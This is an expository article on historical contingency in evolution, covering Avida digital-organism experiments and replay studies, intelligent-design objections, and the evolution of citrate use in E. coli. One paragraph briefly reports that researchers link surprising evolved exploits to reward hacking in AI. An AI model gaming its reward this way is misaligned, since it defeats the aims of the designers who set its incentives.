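The 23 lineages took between 51 and 721 steps to reach EQU. In principle, 16 mutations would have been enough, because the ancestor already contained three of the 19 instructions in the hand-written program. Lenski and colleagues call the step that first produced EQU the pivotal mutation. It was a single mutation in 19 populations and two mutations that occurred together in the other four. Some pivotal mutations changed an instruction, while others inserted, duplicated or deleted instructions.

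The resulting programs also differed widely. The first genomes to perform EQU had between 49 and 356 instructions, of which 17 to 43 (median 28) were necessary for EQU. These counts are minimum estimates, because removing one instruction at a time does not detect instructions that have backups. The genome with 17 necessary instructions, fewer than in the hand-written program, contained such backups.

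Just before EQU evolved, the parents performed between four and eight of the simpler functions, with a median of seven. Each simpler function was missing from at least one parent. This is limited evidence that EQU can evolve without a given function, because a lineage could have used the function earlier and then lost it. The case-study lineage, for example, performed NAND until one step before EQU evolved. The finding fits well with the results from the 36 reduced reward schemes, but neither result rules out that some functions made EQU much more likely to evolve.

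Of the 23 pivotal mutations that produced EQU, 20 destroyed at least one function that the parent had performed, and 13 made copying less efficient. Rewards for simpler functions brought populations close to EQU, but 20 of the 23 mutations would have reduced fitness if EQU itself had not been rewarded.

### Did the researchers stack the deck?

Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to object that they had "stacked the deck" by choosing a function that organisms could build from simpler, useful ones. They replied that evolutionary theory requires such simpler functions, and that EQU never evolved when they were not rewarded. The experiment tested both parts of the theory's prediction, that selection can build a complex feature when useful intermediates exist and will rarely do so otherwise.

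The objection came mainly from supporters of intelligent design, who argue that evolution cannot explain some features of living things and that a designer must have made them. One of them, the biochemist Michael Behe, calls a system irreducibly complex if removing any one part stops it from working, and he holds that evolution cannot build such systems step by step. Hoppe (2004), in *Evolving Complex Stuff*, points out that EQU programs meet this definition. The program in the case study evolved even though removing any one of 35 instructions destroyed the function.

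Another supporter, William Dembski, objected that the simulation assumes what it should prove, that complex systems can always be built up from simpler working ones. Hoppe answers that the experiment only tested whether evolution can build a complex system in this way. That is right, and the EQU-only runs included an environment without useful intermediates. But Dembski has a point about the limits of the result, since Avida can't show that the parts of a particular biological system were once useful separately. Showing that requires evidence about the system itself, such as the work Hoppe refers to on blood clotting, the immune system and the bacterial flagellum.

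Another version of the objection is that success was guaranteed. Casey Luskin of the Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design, wrote that EQU "was destined to evolve". Hoppe (2005) replies in *Desperately Dissing Avida* that nobody knew beforehand whether it would, and that none of the 23 lineages arrived at the hand-written program. The 23 also performed 17 different combinations of the simpler functions. A more direct answer is that EQU failed to evolve in 27 of the 50 populations, even with every reward in place.

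Winston Ewert raised the opposite worry, that the parts of these programs are so simple that chance could assemble them. Hoppe (2014) responds in *Once again, desperately dissing Avida* that the EQU-only runs already tested this. Those runs produced about a billion genotypes, an average of 21.5 million per population, and none performed EQU.

The size of the rewards is a more serious issue. Nelson and Sanford (2011), in *The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms*, note that even the smallest reward doubles fitness, which is extremely rare for a mutation in nature. In 20 runs without any rewards, mutation alone produced each of the seven simplest functions in at least 60% of runs, but never XOR or EQU. When they then tried small rewards, no new function spread if its reward raised fitness by about 7.5% or less, and only about half spread at around 20%.

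These thresholds apply to Avida under particular settings. Nelson and Sanford mention a mutation in *E. coli* that raised fitness by only 1.4% and still took over its population within 2,000 generations. Selection preserves weak advantages more easily in large populations with low mutation rates, but their Avida populations had at most 3,600 organisms and 0.85 mutations per genome per generation. The experiments do show that the 46% success rate depends heavily on the rewards.

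Their runs with the default rewards suggest that other settings may matter too. The ancestor was twice as long as in the 2003 experiment, and the mutation rate per genome was almost four times as high. On average, 8.6 of the nine functions spread to at least half of the population. An average that high means that EQU was among them in at least 17 of the 30 runs, and probably in more, since EQU was presumably not the only function missing.

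Researchers choose the rewards, but they do not fully control what evolves. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers in the field, describes another Avida experiment in which some populations unexpectedly evolved genomes about twice as long as the rest. The ancestor's program copied one instruction at a time and checked after each copy whether it had reached the end. In some organisms with an odd number of instructions, a mutation added a second copying instruction, so the program checked only after every two copies. It therefore passed the end without stopping and copied the whole genome again.

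The collection connects such surprises with reward hacking in AI, because in both cases designers struggle to foresee what their incentives will encourage. EQU is a simpler case because the researchers chose it in advance and rewarded functions that could lead to it, whereas nobody deliberately rewards the steps towards an exploit.

### What the 27 failures show

Every run stopped after 100,000 updates, so a failure means only that a population had not evolved EQU by then. Statisticians call such observations censored. The case-study population evolved EQU at update 27,450 and would have counted as a failure if the researchers had stopped at 25,000.

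If EQU arose at the same constant rate in every population, runs twice as long would succeed in 1 − (27/50)² = 71% of cases, and runs three times as long in 84%. But the rate is unlikely to be constant. It must start close to zero, because the ancestor cannot perform even the simplest function. Some of the 27 populations that did not evolve EQU may have been close to doing so when their runs ended, in which case doubling the time could raise the success rate above 71%.

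Other populations may have been stuck because almost every route from their genomes to EQU passed through very harmful mutations. If half of all populations eventually became stuck, the share of successes would level off at about 50% however long the runs lasted. A count of 23 of 50 at one point in time is compatible with both possibilities.

If most of the 23 populations evolved EQU early and hardly any did so near the end, many of the remaining populations were probably stuck. If populations were still evolving it at a steady rate when the experiment ended, more would probably have followed. The range of 51 to 721 steps does not show when EQU evolved, because the time per step can vary widely. The case-study lineage took its first 17 steps in 1,118 updates, but later needed 2,879 updates for a single step.

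A fixed stopping time also makes a slower process look less reliable. Hoppe reports that in his own Avida runs with smaller differences between the rewards, organisms still evolved the most complex functions but took longer. With such rewards, an experiment that stopped all runs at the same update could record fewer successes even if every population would eventually succeed.

Barton and Zuidema asked whether biologists could use the mutation rates and fitnesses to predict how long EQU should take to evolve. They thought this should be possible because the computer preserves the complete fossil record. For the 27 populations that did not evolve EQU, replay experiments would be a more direct test.

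## Later Avida experiments that changed or replayed the history

One lineage reached EQU through a mutation that halved its fitness. This shows that harmful steps can matter, but to learn how populations would do without them, researchers have to change the history and run evolution again. Digital organisms allow this in ways that bacteria do not. In the 2003 article *Digital Evolution*, Lenski describes an "impossible" experiment in which the software tests each mutation before it enters the population and allows or blocks it depending on its effect on fitness.

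### Populations without harmful mutations

Covert (2010) reports such an experiment in *On the Beneficial Effects of Deleterious Mutations*. Populations of up to 10,000 organisms evolved for 250,000 updates, or about 45,000 generations. Every genome had 50 instructions, each offspring could carry at most one new mutation, and organisms earned the usual rewards for performing the nine logic functions. Before a mutant entered the population, Avida ran it on a separate virtual processor and compared its fitness with its parent's.

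Restoring the parent's genome is the simplest way to remove a harmful mutation, but it reduces the supply of new mutations, which could slow evolution even if the harmful ones were useless. In other treatments, the software therefore replaced each harmful mutation with another random one, redrawing until one was allowed. This maintained the supply but increased the number of lethal mutations, so one treatment replaced those too. Two of the five treatments left mutations in place if they changed fitness by less than 1%. Covert used similar methods on other classes of mutation, with 50 populations in each treatment and 50 unaltered controls.

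| Mutations removed | Treatments | Treatments that ended significantly less fit than the controls |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 5 | 5 |
| Neutral | 5 | 3 |
| Harmful and neutral | 5 | 5 |
| Lethal | 2 | 0 |

The last row is a check on the method. An organism that cannot reproduce has no descendants, so removing lethal mutations should make little difference.

Covert measured the fitness of the most common genotype at the end of each run rather than whether it performed EQU, so these results are not directly comparable with the 23 of 50. In every treatment without harmful mutations, at least one population matched the best controls. Populations can therefore reach high fitness without harmful steps, but they do so less often.

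A harmful mutation can also persist in a successful lineage by hitchhiking. To distinguish hitchhikers from mutations that contributed to later improvement, Covert undid the harmful mutation in every later genome of the lineage that still carried it and recalculated fitness. Suppose fitness is 10 before the mutation and 8 after it, and a descendant later reaches 40. If that descendant would have a fitness of 50 without the mutation, the mutation is still harmful and only hitchhiked. If it would have a fitness of 9, the improvement depends on the mutation.

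Even then, the mutation may have been just one of many possible routes, taken by chance. Covert therefore restarted evolution from the genotype with the mutation and from its parent, and disallowed further harmful mutations in both sets of populations. If the mutation was a real stepping stone, the populations that started with it should end up fitter.

In a later summary, Covert counts 36 initially harmful mutations in the 50 control populations that became beneficial in combination with other mutations and allowed further improvements. Only 11 were necessary for the population's continued evolution, so at most 11 of the 50 populations depended on such a mutation. In one case in Covert's dissertation, the harmful mutation replaced an earlier change that had made copying faster. That earlier change gave a small advantage but made EQU difficult or impossible to evolve.

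Covert, Lenski and colleagues (2013), in *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones in adaptive evolution*, found that the benefit shrank or disappeared when they substantially raised or lowered the mutation rate. Barton and Zuidema's formula predicts this result at low rates. Sexual recombination did not remove the benefit, although it might have separated useful pairs of mutations.

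### Losing EQU and evolving it again

Yedid, Ofria and Lenski (2008) studied what happens when a mass extinction removes EQU from a community of digital organisms. They caused the extinctions by making resources temporarily scarce, and focused on cases in which the lineage that had performed EQU survived without the function. They then restarted evolution from two kinds of survivor: the most abundant surviving member of the old EQU lineage, and the organism whose descendants had regained EQU after the extinction.

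Whether EQU returned depended on chance, on the history recorded in the genome and on the other organisms present. Lineages that regained it often reused much of the old machinery, though the amount varied widely. A population that has lost a novelty may therefore be much more or less likely to evolve it again than its ancestor was to evolve it in the first place.

### Can selection erase a long history?

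When Travisano and colleagues moved *E. coli* from glucose to maltose, selection largely erased the effect of history on fitness. They speculated that a much longer history might have effects that selection could not erase. Bundy, Ofria and Lenski tested this idea in Avida in *How the footprint of history shapes the evolution of digital organisms* (2021).

Ten populations from one ancestor evolved for 500,000 updates, about 66,000 generations on average, in an environment that rewarded 38 logic functions. The team took the most common genotype from each population after 20,000, 100,000 and 500,000 updates, which gave 30 founders, ten each with a shallow, intermediate or deep history. Each founder started ten populations in each of two new environments. These 600 populations evolved for another 100,000 updates. The "Overlapping" environment rewarded the 38 old functions and 38 new ones, while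 the "Orthogonal" environment rewarded only the new ones.

The design separates three influences on a trait such as fitness:

- Adaptation is the average change between the founders and the populations descended from them.
- Chance is the variation among the ten populations that share a founder and an environment.
- History is the variation between groups of populations with different founders.

If all populations end at about the same fitness regardless of their founders' fitness, adaptation has erased the effect of history. If they all improve by a similar amount but keep the same fitness ranking as their founders, both adaptation and history matter.

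In the Orthogonal environment, adaptation affected fitness far more than history did, even in populations with the deepest history. In the Overlapping environment, history and adaptation were equally important for the fitness of those populations. Genome length was under weak selection and depended mostly on history and chance in both environments. Wagenaar and Adami had earlier found a similar pattern in *Influence of chance, history, and adaptation on digital evolution*, where history mattered more when the old and new environments were alike.

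Part of the effect in the Overlapping environment may be inheritance. The ten original populations grew further apart in fitness over time, and where the old functions are still rewarded, a founder's descendants inherit its fitness advantage. Such an effect of history can be large without any change in a population's chance of evolving something new. Measuring that chance requires counting how often a particular novelty evolves in replays started from different points in the past.

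### Building a curve of replay success

Ferguson and Ofria (2023), in *Potentiating Mutations Facilitate the Evolution of Associative Learning in Digital Organisms*, did this for a simple form of learning. Each organism follows a path by moving forward, turning left or turning right. It can sense a number, the cue, that indicates the correct move. The cue for forward is always 0, but the cues for left and right are random numbers that change with every birth, so no genome can encode them. Every path has a left turn before its first right turn. An organism can therefore solve the task by storing the first positive cue it meets as "left" and treating any other positive cue as "right".

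The team ran 200 populations for 250,000 updates, about 3,600 generations. At the end, 16 of them (8%, with a 95% interval of about 5% to 13%) showed learning. Another 140 relied on error correction, in which an organism makes a wrong turn, backs up and tries again.

Ferguson and Ofria then chose four lineages that had evolved learning and built a curve for each:

1. They traced the line of descent from the ancestor to the most common genotype at the end of the run, counting steps as in the EQU case study.
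2. At every 50th step, up to step 1,000, they started 50 new populations from that genotype and gave them the time that had remained in the original run. A genotype that first appeared at update 150,000 got another 100,000 updates.
3. They plotted the percentage of these populations that evolved learning against the step number.
4. They found the stretch of 50 or 100 steps with the largest rise and repeated the procedure for every step within it.

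A few replays died out before their founder reproduced, and the team left them out of the percentages. Replaying fifty steps at full resolution requires 2,500 additional populations.

The curve is expected to rise because researchers chose lineages that had succeeded, so the informative part is when it rises and how abruptly. Suppose 8% of populations evolve learning. If researchers could replay many whole populations from halfway through their runs, including the ones that fail, the average success rate would still be 8%, even though some populations would have moved towards certain success and many more towards certain failure.

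### Jumps, slow climbs and reversals

All four curves jumped at a single step.

| Lineage | Step with the largest jump | Replay success | Effect on fitness at the time | Further steps until learning appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 484 | rose to 92%, from 20% at step 480 | none | 53 |
| B | 104 | rose from 44% to 80% | beneficial | 91 |
| C | 279 | rose by 64 percentage points | harmful | 26 |
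| D | 548 | rose by 50 percentage points | none | 8 |

Biologists call this potentiation, in which an earlier change makes a novelty more likely without producing it. The later change that first produces the novelty is its actualization. Fitness records alone would not have revealed these potentiating mutations, because two had no effect on fitness when they arose and one reduced it.

Some of the increase was gradual. In lineage B, replay success rose from 4% to 44% over about 50 steps before the jump, then climbed slowly to 98% afterwards. In lineage A, it first passed 50% at step 432, then fell back to 20%. The organisms at that stage had code that stored the cue for a left turn, but they did not yet use it. Later mutations dismantled this code, and the lineage had to evolve a replacement before it could learn.

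The curves are noisy. If two neighbouring genotypes both had a true success rate of 50%, the difference between their measured rates would have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A rise of 25 points, Ferguson and Ofria's threshold for a potentiating mutation, would then appear by chance about once in every three windows of 50 steps, and a rise of 36 points, the smallest in the table, in roughly one window in a hundred. The four jumps are therefore probably real, but picking the largest rise in each window tends to exaggerate its size.

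The team also examined how the mutations worked. Before the jump in lineage C, its organisms chose left or right by testing whether one cue was smaller than the other, which worked only half the time. The mutation at step 279 replaced this test with a check for equality. That broke the organism's existing behaviour, but a mutation six steps later combined with it to raise fitness well above its earlier level. In lineage A, the mutation at step 484 made an important instruction redundant, so a later mutation could change it into a right turn without breaking anything.

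The number of genotypes capable of learning that lie within two mutations does not always predict potentiation. In lineage D, the mutations at step 548 raised that number from under 800 to over 100,000. In lineage C, however, the mutation that raised replay success by 64 points did so by opening a longer route to learning, and the number of learning genotypes nearby fell.

Four lineages are too few to show how common jumps are. To save computing time, Ferguson and Ofria chose the three shortest of the 16 successful lineages and the shortest one that had used error correction on the way. A few mutations may have caused most of the change in short lineages, so longer ones might show more gradual curves. The team did not replay any lineages that failed to evolve learning, and sudden drops might be just as common in those.

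### Replaying whole populations from every generation

A replay that starts from a single genotype measures that genotype's prospects when it has the whole grid to itself, but in the original population the genotype may have belonged to one organism among 3,600 and been close to extinction. Ferguson and Lalejini (2026), in *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments*, avoided this problem by restarting from complete copies of the population. They used genetic programming, a simpler system than Avida in which the software scores programs on a task and chooses which ones reproduce.

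The task was to classify whole numbers as small (below 1,000), large (above 2,000) or neither. Of 1,000 populations, each with 500 programs and 200 generations to evolve, three produced a perfect solution and 529 got stuck at a score of 75%. The populations began with different random programs, so they were not strict replicates, but every replay of a given generation started from an identical population.

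Ferguson and Lalejini restarted the three successful populations from every generation up to the one with the solution, 100 times each, or about 36,700 runs in all. They measured replay success, the share of restarts that reached the solution. In Population A, the best score rose from 48% to 75% at generation 28, with no substantial change in replay success. At generation 39, replay success jumped from 1% to 40% while the best score stayed the same. In Population B, replay success jumped from 5% to 62% at generation 93, when the best score rose by a single point. Population C improved its score for a long time without becoming more likely to succeed, and its replay success fell substantially at times. A single event during generation 170 then raised its chance of success and led to the solution.

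The jump in Population A did not coincide with any mutation in the dominant lineage. A useful variant may have arisen earlier in a few programs and become common enough by generation 39 that chance was unlikely to eliminate it. Replays from one genotype per step would miss such an event, because each replay starts after the genotype has survived.

The spread of a beneficial mutation can also help a population cross a fitness valley. Ferguson and Lalejini describe earlier work in which Ferguson and colleagues replayed populations where such a mutation was spreading. Selection is temporarily weaker at the leading edge of the spread, so organisms there can survive with harmful mutations long enough to acquire others that compensate for them.

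When a step contains two mutations, as in lineages B and D, an ordinary replay cannot separate their effects. Ferguson and Lalejini recommend engineered replays, in which researchers start evolution from a genotype that never existed, built with only one of the two mutations. They also caution that nobody yet knows whether what potentiates success in one population would do so in another.

### What the choice of rewards decides

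The researchers who designed these experiments decided what counted as an improvement, but the rewards they set did not fully determine what evolved. *Genetically integrated traits and rugged adaptive landscapes in digital organisms* compares two Avida environments that differed only in that performing AND reduced fitness in one of them. In that environment, 47 of 100 populations lost the function. The mutation that destroyed AND was beneficial in the 46 cases that the researchers could analyse. The other 53 populations kept AND even though it reduced their fitness.

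The 8% success rate for learning depends on similar choices. Each correct move raised fitness by 25%, so an organism with the maximum score of 300 was about 10²⁹ times as fit as one with a score of zero. Because the first turn was always left, organisms needed to remember only one cue. With smaller rewards, or with turns in random order, the success rate might be much lower and the curves might have a different shape. In the experiment by Bundy and colleagues, whether a deep history mattered depended largely on whether the designers kept rewarding the old functions.

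The depth of the valleys that Covert's populations crossed, and the benefit of crossing them, also depend on the rewards. The experiments can therefore show that harmful mutations sometimes serve as stepping stones and that one mutation can transform a lineage's prospects, but not how often either happens in nature. Testing many reward schemes, as Lenski and colleagues did for EQU, would show which results are robust within Avida. In an experiment with bacteria, researchers still choose the food and temperature, but the cell's biochemistry determines each mutation's effect on fitness.

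## E. coli: one population of twelve evolved growth on citrate

In the Long-Term Evolution Experiment, the bacteria live on glucose in a medium that also contains citrate. Biologists label bacteria Cit+ if they can grow on citrate when oxygen is present and Cit− if they cannot. One of the twelve populations became Cit+ after about 31,000 generations. Researchers used frozen samples of that population to test whether its history had made the change more likely.

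### Twelve flasks and an unused food

Each day, a researcher transfers 0.1 millilitres of each culture into 9.9 millilitres of fresh medium. The bacteria multiply until the glucose runs out. At the start of the experiment, each flask held about 500 million cells at that point. The populations must double log₂(100), or about 6.64, times a day to make up for the 100-fold dilution, and each doubling is one generation. The laboratory freezes samples every 500 generations, which is about every 75 days.

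The experiment had only twelve populations because the machine that swirls the flasks could hold no more. In *The Forever Experiment*, by Darwin's Spectre, a colleague who recruited Lenski to the University of California, Irvine, recalls arguing for 30 to 50.

Six of the populations descend from a variant with one extra mutation that lets it use the sugar arabinose. The mutation doesn't affect fitness in the flasks, but it makes colonies white instead of red on an indicator plate, so researchers can tell the two groups apart. The population that became Cit+, called Ara−3, belongs to the red group.

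The medium contains about twelve citrate molecules for every glucose molecule (1,700 and 139 micromoles per litre). Lenski kept glucose scarce so that the populations would stay fairly small and their evolution would be easier to follow. The abundance of citrate is a historical accident. Blount traces it to 1949, when the microbiologist Bernard Davis found that adding citrate to a medium helped penicillin kill bacteria. Biologists later learned that citrate helps cells take up iron by keeping it dissolved, but the standard recipe still contains far more citrate than this requires.

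*E. coli* has the enzymes to break down citrate inside the cell, and without oxygen it can ferment citrate if another food is available. With oxygen present, the only known obstacle to growing on citrate is getting it into the cell. Before this experiment, there was one published report, from 1982, of a spontaneous *E. coli* mutant that could take up citrate in the presence of oxygen.

Billions of mutations occurred in each of the twelve populations during the first 30,000 generations. The genome has about 4.6 million base pairs, each of which can change in three ways, so every possible single-base change had probably occurred many times in each population. If one such change could have made the ancestor Cit+, several populations would probably have evolved the trait early.

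The experiment moved to Jeffrey Barrick's laboratory at the University of Texas at Austin in 2022, and returned to Michigan State University when Barrick did. The Long-Term Evolution Experiment's *Return of the coli* (2025) reports that the experiment restarted there on 10 September 2025, and that the laboratory froze the samples for generation 82,500 that November. The populations go through about 2,400 generations in an uninterrupted year.

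Ara−3 was still the only population that used citrate when the experiment reached generation 80,000 in August 2024, according to Barrick Lab's *80,000 Generations*. By then the other eleven had evolved for more than twice as long as Ara−3 took to start using citrate. Ara−3 was 2,500 generations behind most of the others because the laboratory had restarted it from older samples after contamination.

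### A cloudy flask

After a day's growth the cultures are normally only slightly cloudy, because there is so little glucose. On 25 January 2003, Tim Cooper found Ara−3 much cloudier than the rest, which had always meant contamination before. The colonies looked like *E. coli*, but the laboratory discarded the culture and restarted the population in March from the sample frozen at generation 33,000. About three weeks later, near generation 33,127, the population turned cloudy again, and within days it was about ten times as cloudy as the others.

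This time researchers tested whether the bacteria could grow on citrate alone, and they could. Like the ancestor of Ara−3, they could not use arabinose, and they were resistant to one virus and sensitive to another. DNA sequencing gave the most convincing evidence that they were not contaminants. The Cit+ bacteria shared mutations in two genes with earlier members of Ara−3, and these mutations distinguished Ara−3 from every other population.

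Sequencing also resolved a more recent suspicion of contamination. In 2024, a population that should have formed white colonies began to form red ones, as if bacteria from another flask had got in. The Long-Term Evolution Experiment's *LTEE Updates* (2025) reports that sequencing showed the red bacteria belonged to the same population. A new mutation had exactly reversed the one that separated the two founding strains.

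In *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation* (2008), Blount, Borland and Lenski tested 1,280 clones from seven frozen samples of Ara−3 to find out when the change began.

| Generation | Share of clones that were Cit+ |
|---|---|
| 30,000, 30,500 and 31,000 | none found |
| 31,500 | about 0.5% |
| 32,000 | 15% |
| 32,500 | 19% |
| 33,000 | about 1.1% |

If the team tested the same number of clones from each sample, about 183, then 0.5% is a single clone. By the rule of three, finding no Cit+ clones at generation 31,000 is compatible with a Cit+ share of up to 1.6%, so the first Cit+ cells may have appeared somewhat earlier than the table suggests.

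The fall from 19% to about 1% shows that the new trait could easily have disappeared. The early Cit+ cells used citrate so poorly that they hardly grew for many hours after the glucose ran out. The team suspects that a Cit− lineage acquired a mutation that made it better at competing for glucose and began to displace the Cit+ cells. Cit+ cells became dominant only after one or more further mutations improved their use of citrate, a process biologists call refinement. The population then grew several-fold between generations 33,000 and 33,500. Cit− cells survived as a small minority because they grew faster on glucose.

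The first Cit+ cells were so weak that similar cells might have gone unnoticed in other flasks. The team looked for them in 220 cultures and more than 3,500 clones from the other eleven populations, mostly from generation 41,500, and found none.

### Two explanations

Blount, Borland and Lenski considered two explanations for why citrate use evolved so late and only once. It may have required an extremely rare mutation, such as a particular chromosomal inversion, that could have happened in any population at any time. Or it may have been contingent on earlier mutations in Ara−3.

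One Cit+ population in twelve fits both explanations, but replaying evolution from clones of different generations can distinguish between them. If the population was only waiting for a rare mutation, clones from every generation should become Cit+ at the same low rate. If its history mattered, later clones should do so more often. Both explanations could be partly right, because the final mutation might be rare even in a potentiated cell.

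### Three replay experiments

The first experiment recreated the original conditions. The team founded 72 populations, six from each of twelve points between the ancestor and generation 32,500, and transferred them daily for about 3,700 generations, or a year and a half. Four populations became Cit+, the earliest after 750 generations. All four descended from clones of generation 30,500 or later.

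The second experiment used large numbers of cells instead of long evolution. The team spread about 390 million cells on each of 340 plates that contained citrate but no glucose, and waited 59 days. Cit+ colonies grew on five plates, all spread with clones from generation 32,000 or 32,500.

For the third experiment, the team grew 2,800 cultures of 10 to 20 billion cells each, spread each culture on a citrate plate and waited 45 days. Eight cultures produced Cit+ mutants, including two from the same generation-20,000 clone.

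| Age of the founding clones | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor to generation 15,000 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 800 |
| Generations 20,000 to 29,000 | 0 of 24 | 0 of 120 | 4 of 1,000 |
| Generations 30,000 to 32,500 | 4 of 36 | 5 of 180 | 4 of 1,000 |
| Total | 4 of 72 | 5 of 340 | 8 of 2,800 |

No clone from before generation 20,000 produced a Cit+ mutant in any of the three experiments, but the results point to different times for when such mutants became more likely. All nine successes in the first two experiments came from generation 30,500 or later, while four of the eight in the third came from generations 20,000 and 27,000. The third experiment is only modest evidence of a change by generation 20,000. If every culture had had the same chance of success, all eight successes would have fallen among the 2,000 cultures from generation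 20,000 or later about 7% of the time. A sample from one generation may also contain both potentiated and unpotentiated cells, which makes the change harder to date.

The two plate experiments also differed in how often clones from generation 30,000 onwards produced mutants. The second experiment yielded five mutants among about 7 × 10¹⁰ cells, but the third yielded only four among more than 10¹³. This difference of around 200-fold per cell is far too large to be chance and is hard to explain, though crowding on the plates, the length of the wait or differences among the clones may have contributed. The comparison between early and late clones is still fair, because clones of all ages received the same treatment within each experiment.

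The colonies in the third experiment also suggest how many mutations were necessary. Seven of the eight successful plates had several colonies, and one had 137. Like Luria and Delbrück's jackpots, these clusters suggest that a mutation arose while the culture was growing. But the colonies took at least eight days to appear, and in one case 28. Established Cit+ cells form visible colonies on such plates in two or three days, even among dense Cit− cells, so something else must have happened after plating. The team concluded that the change required at least one potentiating mutation in the lineage's past and two later mutations, one in the growing culture and one on the plate.

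### Testing whether later clones did better

To test the pattern statistically, Blount, Borland and Lenski calculated the average generation of the clones that had produced Cit+ mutants. In the first experiment, the four successes came from generations 30,500, 31,500, 32,500 and 32,500, which average 31,750. The average for all 72 populations was 24,917.

A computer then randomly reassigned the four successes among the 72 populations a million times and recalculated the average each time. An average as late as the real one occurred in 0.85% of these shuffled results, but it should be fairly common if clones of all ages were equally likely to become Cit+. The team repeated the test for the other two experiments.

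| Experiment | Successes | Average generation, all replicates | Average generation, successes | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 24,917 | 31,750 | 0.0085 |
| Second | 5 | 28,382 | 32,100 | 0.0007 |
| Third | 8 | 22,571 | 27,563 | 0.0823 |

The third experiment was the largest but gave the weakest result, mainly because of the two mutants from generation 20,000. The test counts several successes from one unusual clone as separate evidence, so if clones differed in their potential for reasons unrelated to their age, the P values would be somewhat too small.

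To combine the experiments, the team converted each P value into a number of standard deviations: 2.39, 3.19 and 1.39. The sum of three independent scores of this kind has a standard deviation of √3, so the combined score is 6.97/√3, or about 4.0. A score that high would occur by chance about three times in 100,000, which agrees with the published P < 0.0001. The experiments are therefore strong evidence against a constant rate, but the test does not measure how much the rate increased.

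### How rare the change remained

Estimating the increase required new data. Researchers could identify potentiated clones only by the fact that they had produced Cit+ mutants, so calculating a rate from those same results would have exaggerated it. The team grew 40 new cultures from each of seven such clones, and two of the 280 cultures produced Cit+ mutants. With an average of 1.1 × 10¹⁰ cells per culture, the zero-class estimate is

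−ln(278/280) / (1.1 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 6.5 × 10⁻¹³ per cell per generation.

The published figure of 6.6 × 10⁻¹³ is very imprecise because it rests on only two successes (95% interval 7.9 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 2.4 × 10⁻¹²). The ancestor produced no mutants, which puts its upper limit at 3.6 × 10⁻¹³.

That limit lies inside the interval for the potentiated clones, so the two ranges overlap. Blount, Borland and Lenski still consider the difference significant, because the ancestor's upper limit is below the best estimate for the potentiated clones. A direct comparison is less convincing. The potentiated clones supplied about 27% of the cells, so if the rates were equal, there would be about a 7% chance that both mutants came from them. Including another 9 × 10¹² cells from clones of the first 15,000 generations, which also produced no mutants, reduces that chance to about 2%.

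The team's conclusion that potentiation at least doubled the rate has the same weakness, since it compares an upper limit for the ancestor's rate with a best estimate for the potentiated strains' rate. The true increase could be less than twofold, or much larger if the ancestor's rate is close to zero. The replay experiments are better evidence that the rate rose at all.

A general rise in mutation rate would also have made later clones more likely to become Cit+. To check this, the team measured how often the same clones regained the ability to use arabinose, which usually takes one particular single-base change. The rate was 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per cell per generation in both the ancestor and the potentiated clones, so potentiation was specific to citrate. An earlier mutation might have been necessary for a later one to have any effect (epistasis), or it might have created a stretch of DNA without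 which the later mutation could not physically occur. Distinguishing between these possibilities required finding the mutations.

Even in potentiated clones, the change to Cit+ was several hundred times rarer than a typical single-letter mutation. A population that produces 500 million new cells a day would gain a new Cit+ mutant about once every 3,000 days, or 20,000 generations, and the daily transfer would eliminate many of these mutants. A potentiated population could therefore easily go 10,000 generations without becoming Cit+, and some of the other eleven populations may have been potentiated for part of their history. Critics argued in 2016 that the long wait was due more to weak selection for citrate use than to the rarity of the change.

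### Eventual winners that started behind

Replays can also separate luck from potential when two lineages compete. In another of the twelve flasks, several lineages were competing at generation 500, and the descendants of one had taken over by generation 1,500. For *Second-Order Selection for Evolvability in a Large Escherichia coli Population* (2011), Woods, Barrick and colleagues revived two clones from the lineage that would win and two from its competitors.

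All four clones were 13% to 23% fitter than the ancestor, but the eventual winners were on average 6.3% less fit than the eventual losers. If that disadvantage had stayed constant, the eventual winners would have died out within about 350 generations.

Woods and colleagues founded ten populations from each clone and let all 40 evolve separately for 883 generations, about as long as the lineages had coexisted in the original flask. The winners' descendants ended up 2.1% fitter on average than the losers' descendants (P = 0.024). If the original victory had been pure luck, the losers' descendants should usually have stayed ahead.

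The team could also follow the first steps of this recovery. Each population began as an equal mix of cells with red and white markers. When a cell gained a beneficial mutation, its colour became more common, and it did so faster if the benefit was larger. The first mutations to spread were about 1.8 percentage points more beneficial in the winners than in the losers. That would have reduced the winners' deficit only to about 4.5%, so they needed further mutations to overtake the losers.

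Part of the difference came from *spoT*, a gene that affects the activity of many others. The team sequenced it in one clone from each population at the end of the replays. Six of the 20 clones descended from the winners had a mutation in it, compared with none of the 20 descended from the losers (P = 0.02). When they inserted the same *spoT* mutation into one original clone of each type, it greatly increased the winner's fitness but had no significant effect on the loser's.

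The losers had a mutation in *topA*, a gene that influences how tightly DNA coils, that removed most or all of the benefit of the *spoT* mutation. The winners had a different *topA* mutation, which changed the neighbouring amino acid in the protein and left the benefit intact. The losers' early mutations had therefore increased their fitness but left them less able to improve further. In Ara−3, by contrast, the replays indicate that earlier mutations made growth on citrate more likely to evolve.

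A higher mutation rate does not explain the winners' advantage, since four sequenced descendants of the winners had 16 new mutations in total and four descendants of the losers had 15. Mutations in the *spoT* gene cannot be the whole explanation either, because 14 of the 20 clones descended from the winners had none.

Luck probably still played a part in the original flask. In the replays, the winners' descendants evolved separately and had 883 generations to catch up, whereas in the original population they had to survive alongside fitter competitors. Even at the end of the replays, some descendants of the losers were fitter than some descendants of the winners. The experiment is good evidence that the winners had more potential, but estimating how often they would have won requires replays with both lineages in the same flask.

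## Which mutations made citrate use possible

The replay experiments showed that later members of Ara−3 were more likely to become Cit+, but not which mutations were responsible. To find them, Blount, Barrick and colleagues sequenced 29 clones, nine of them Cit+, from samples frozen over the population's history (*Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*, 2012). They divide the origin of the trait into three stages, called potentiation, actualization and refinement. Actualization is the easiest to study, because researchers can compare Cit+ cells with close relatives that lack the trait.

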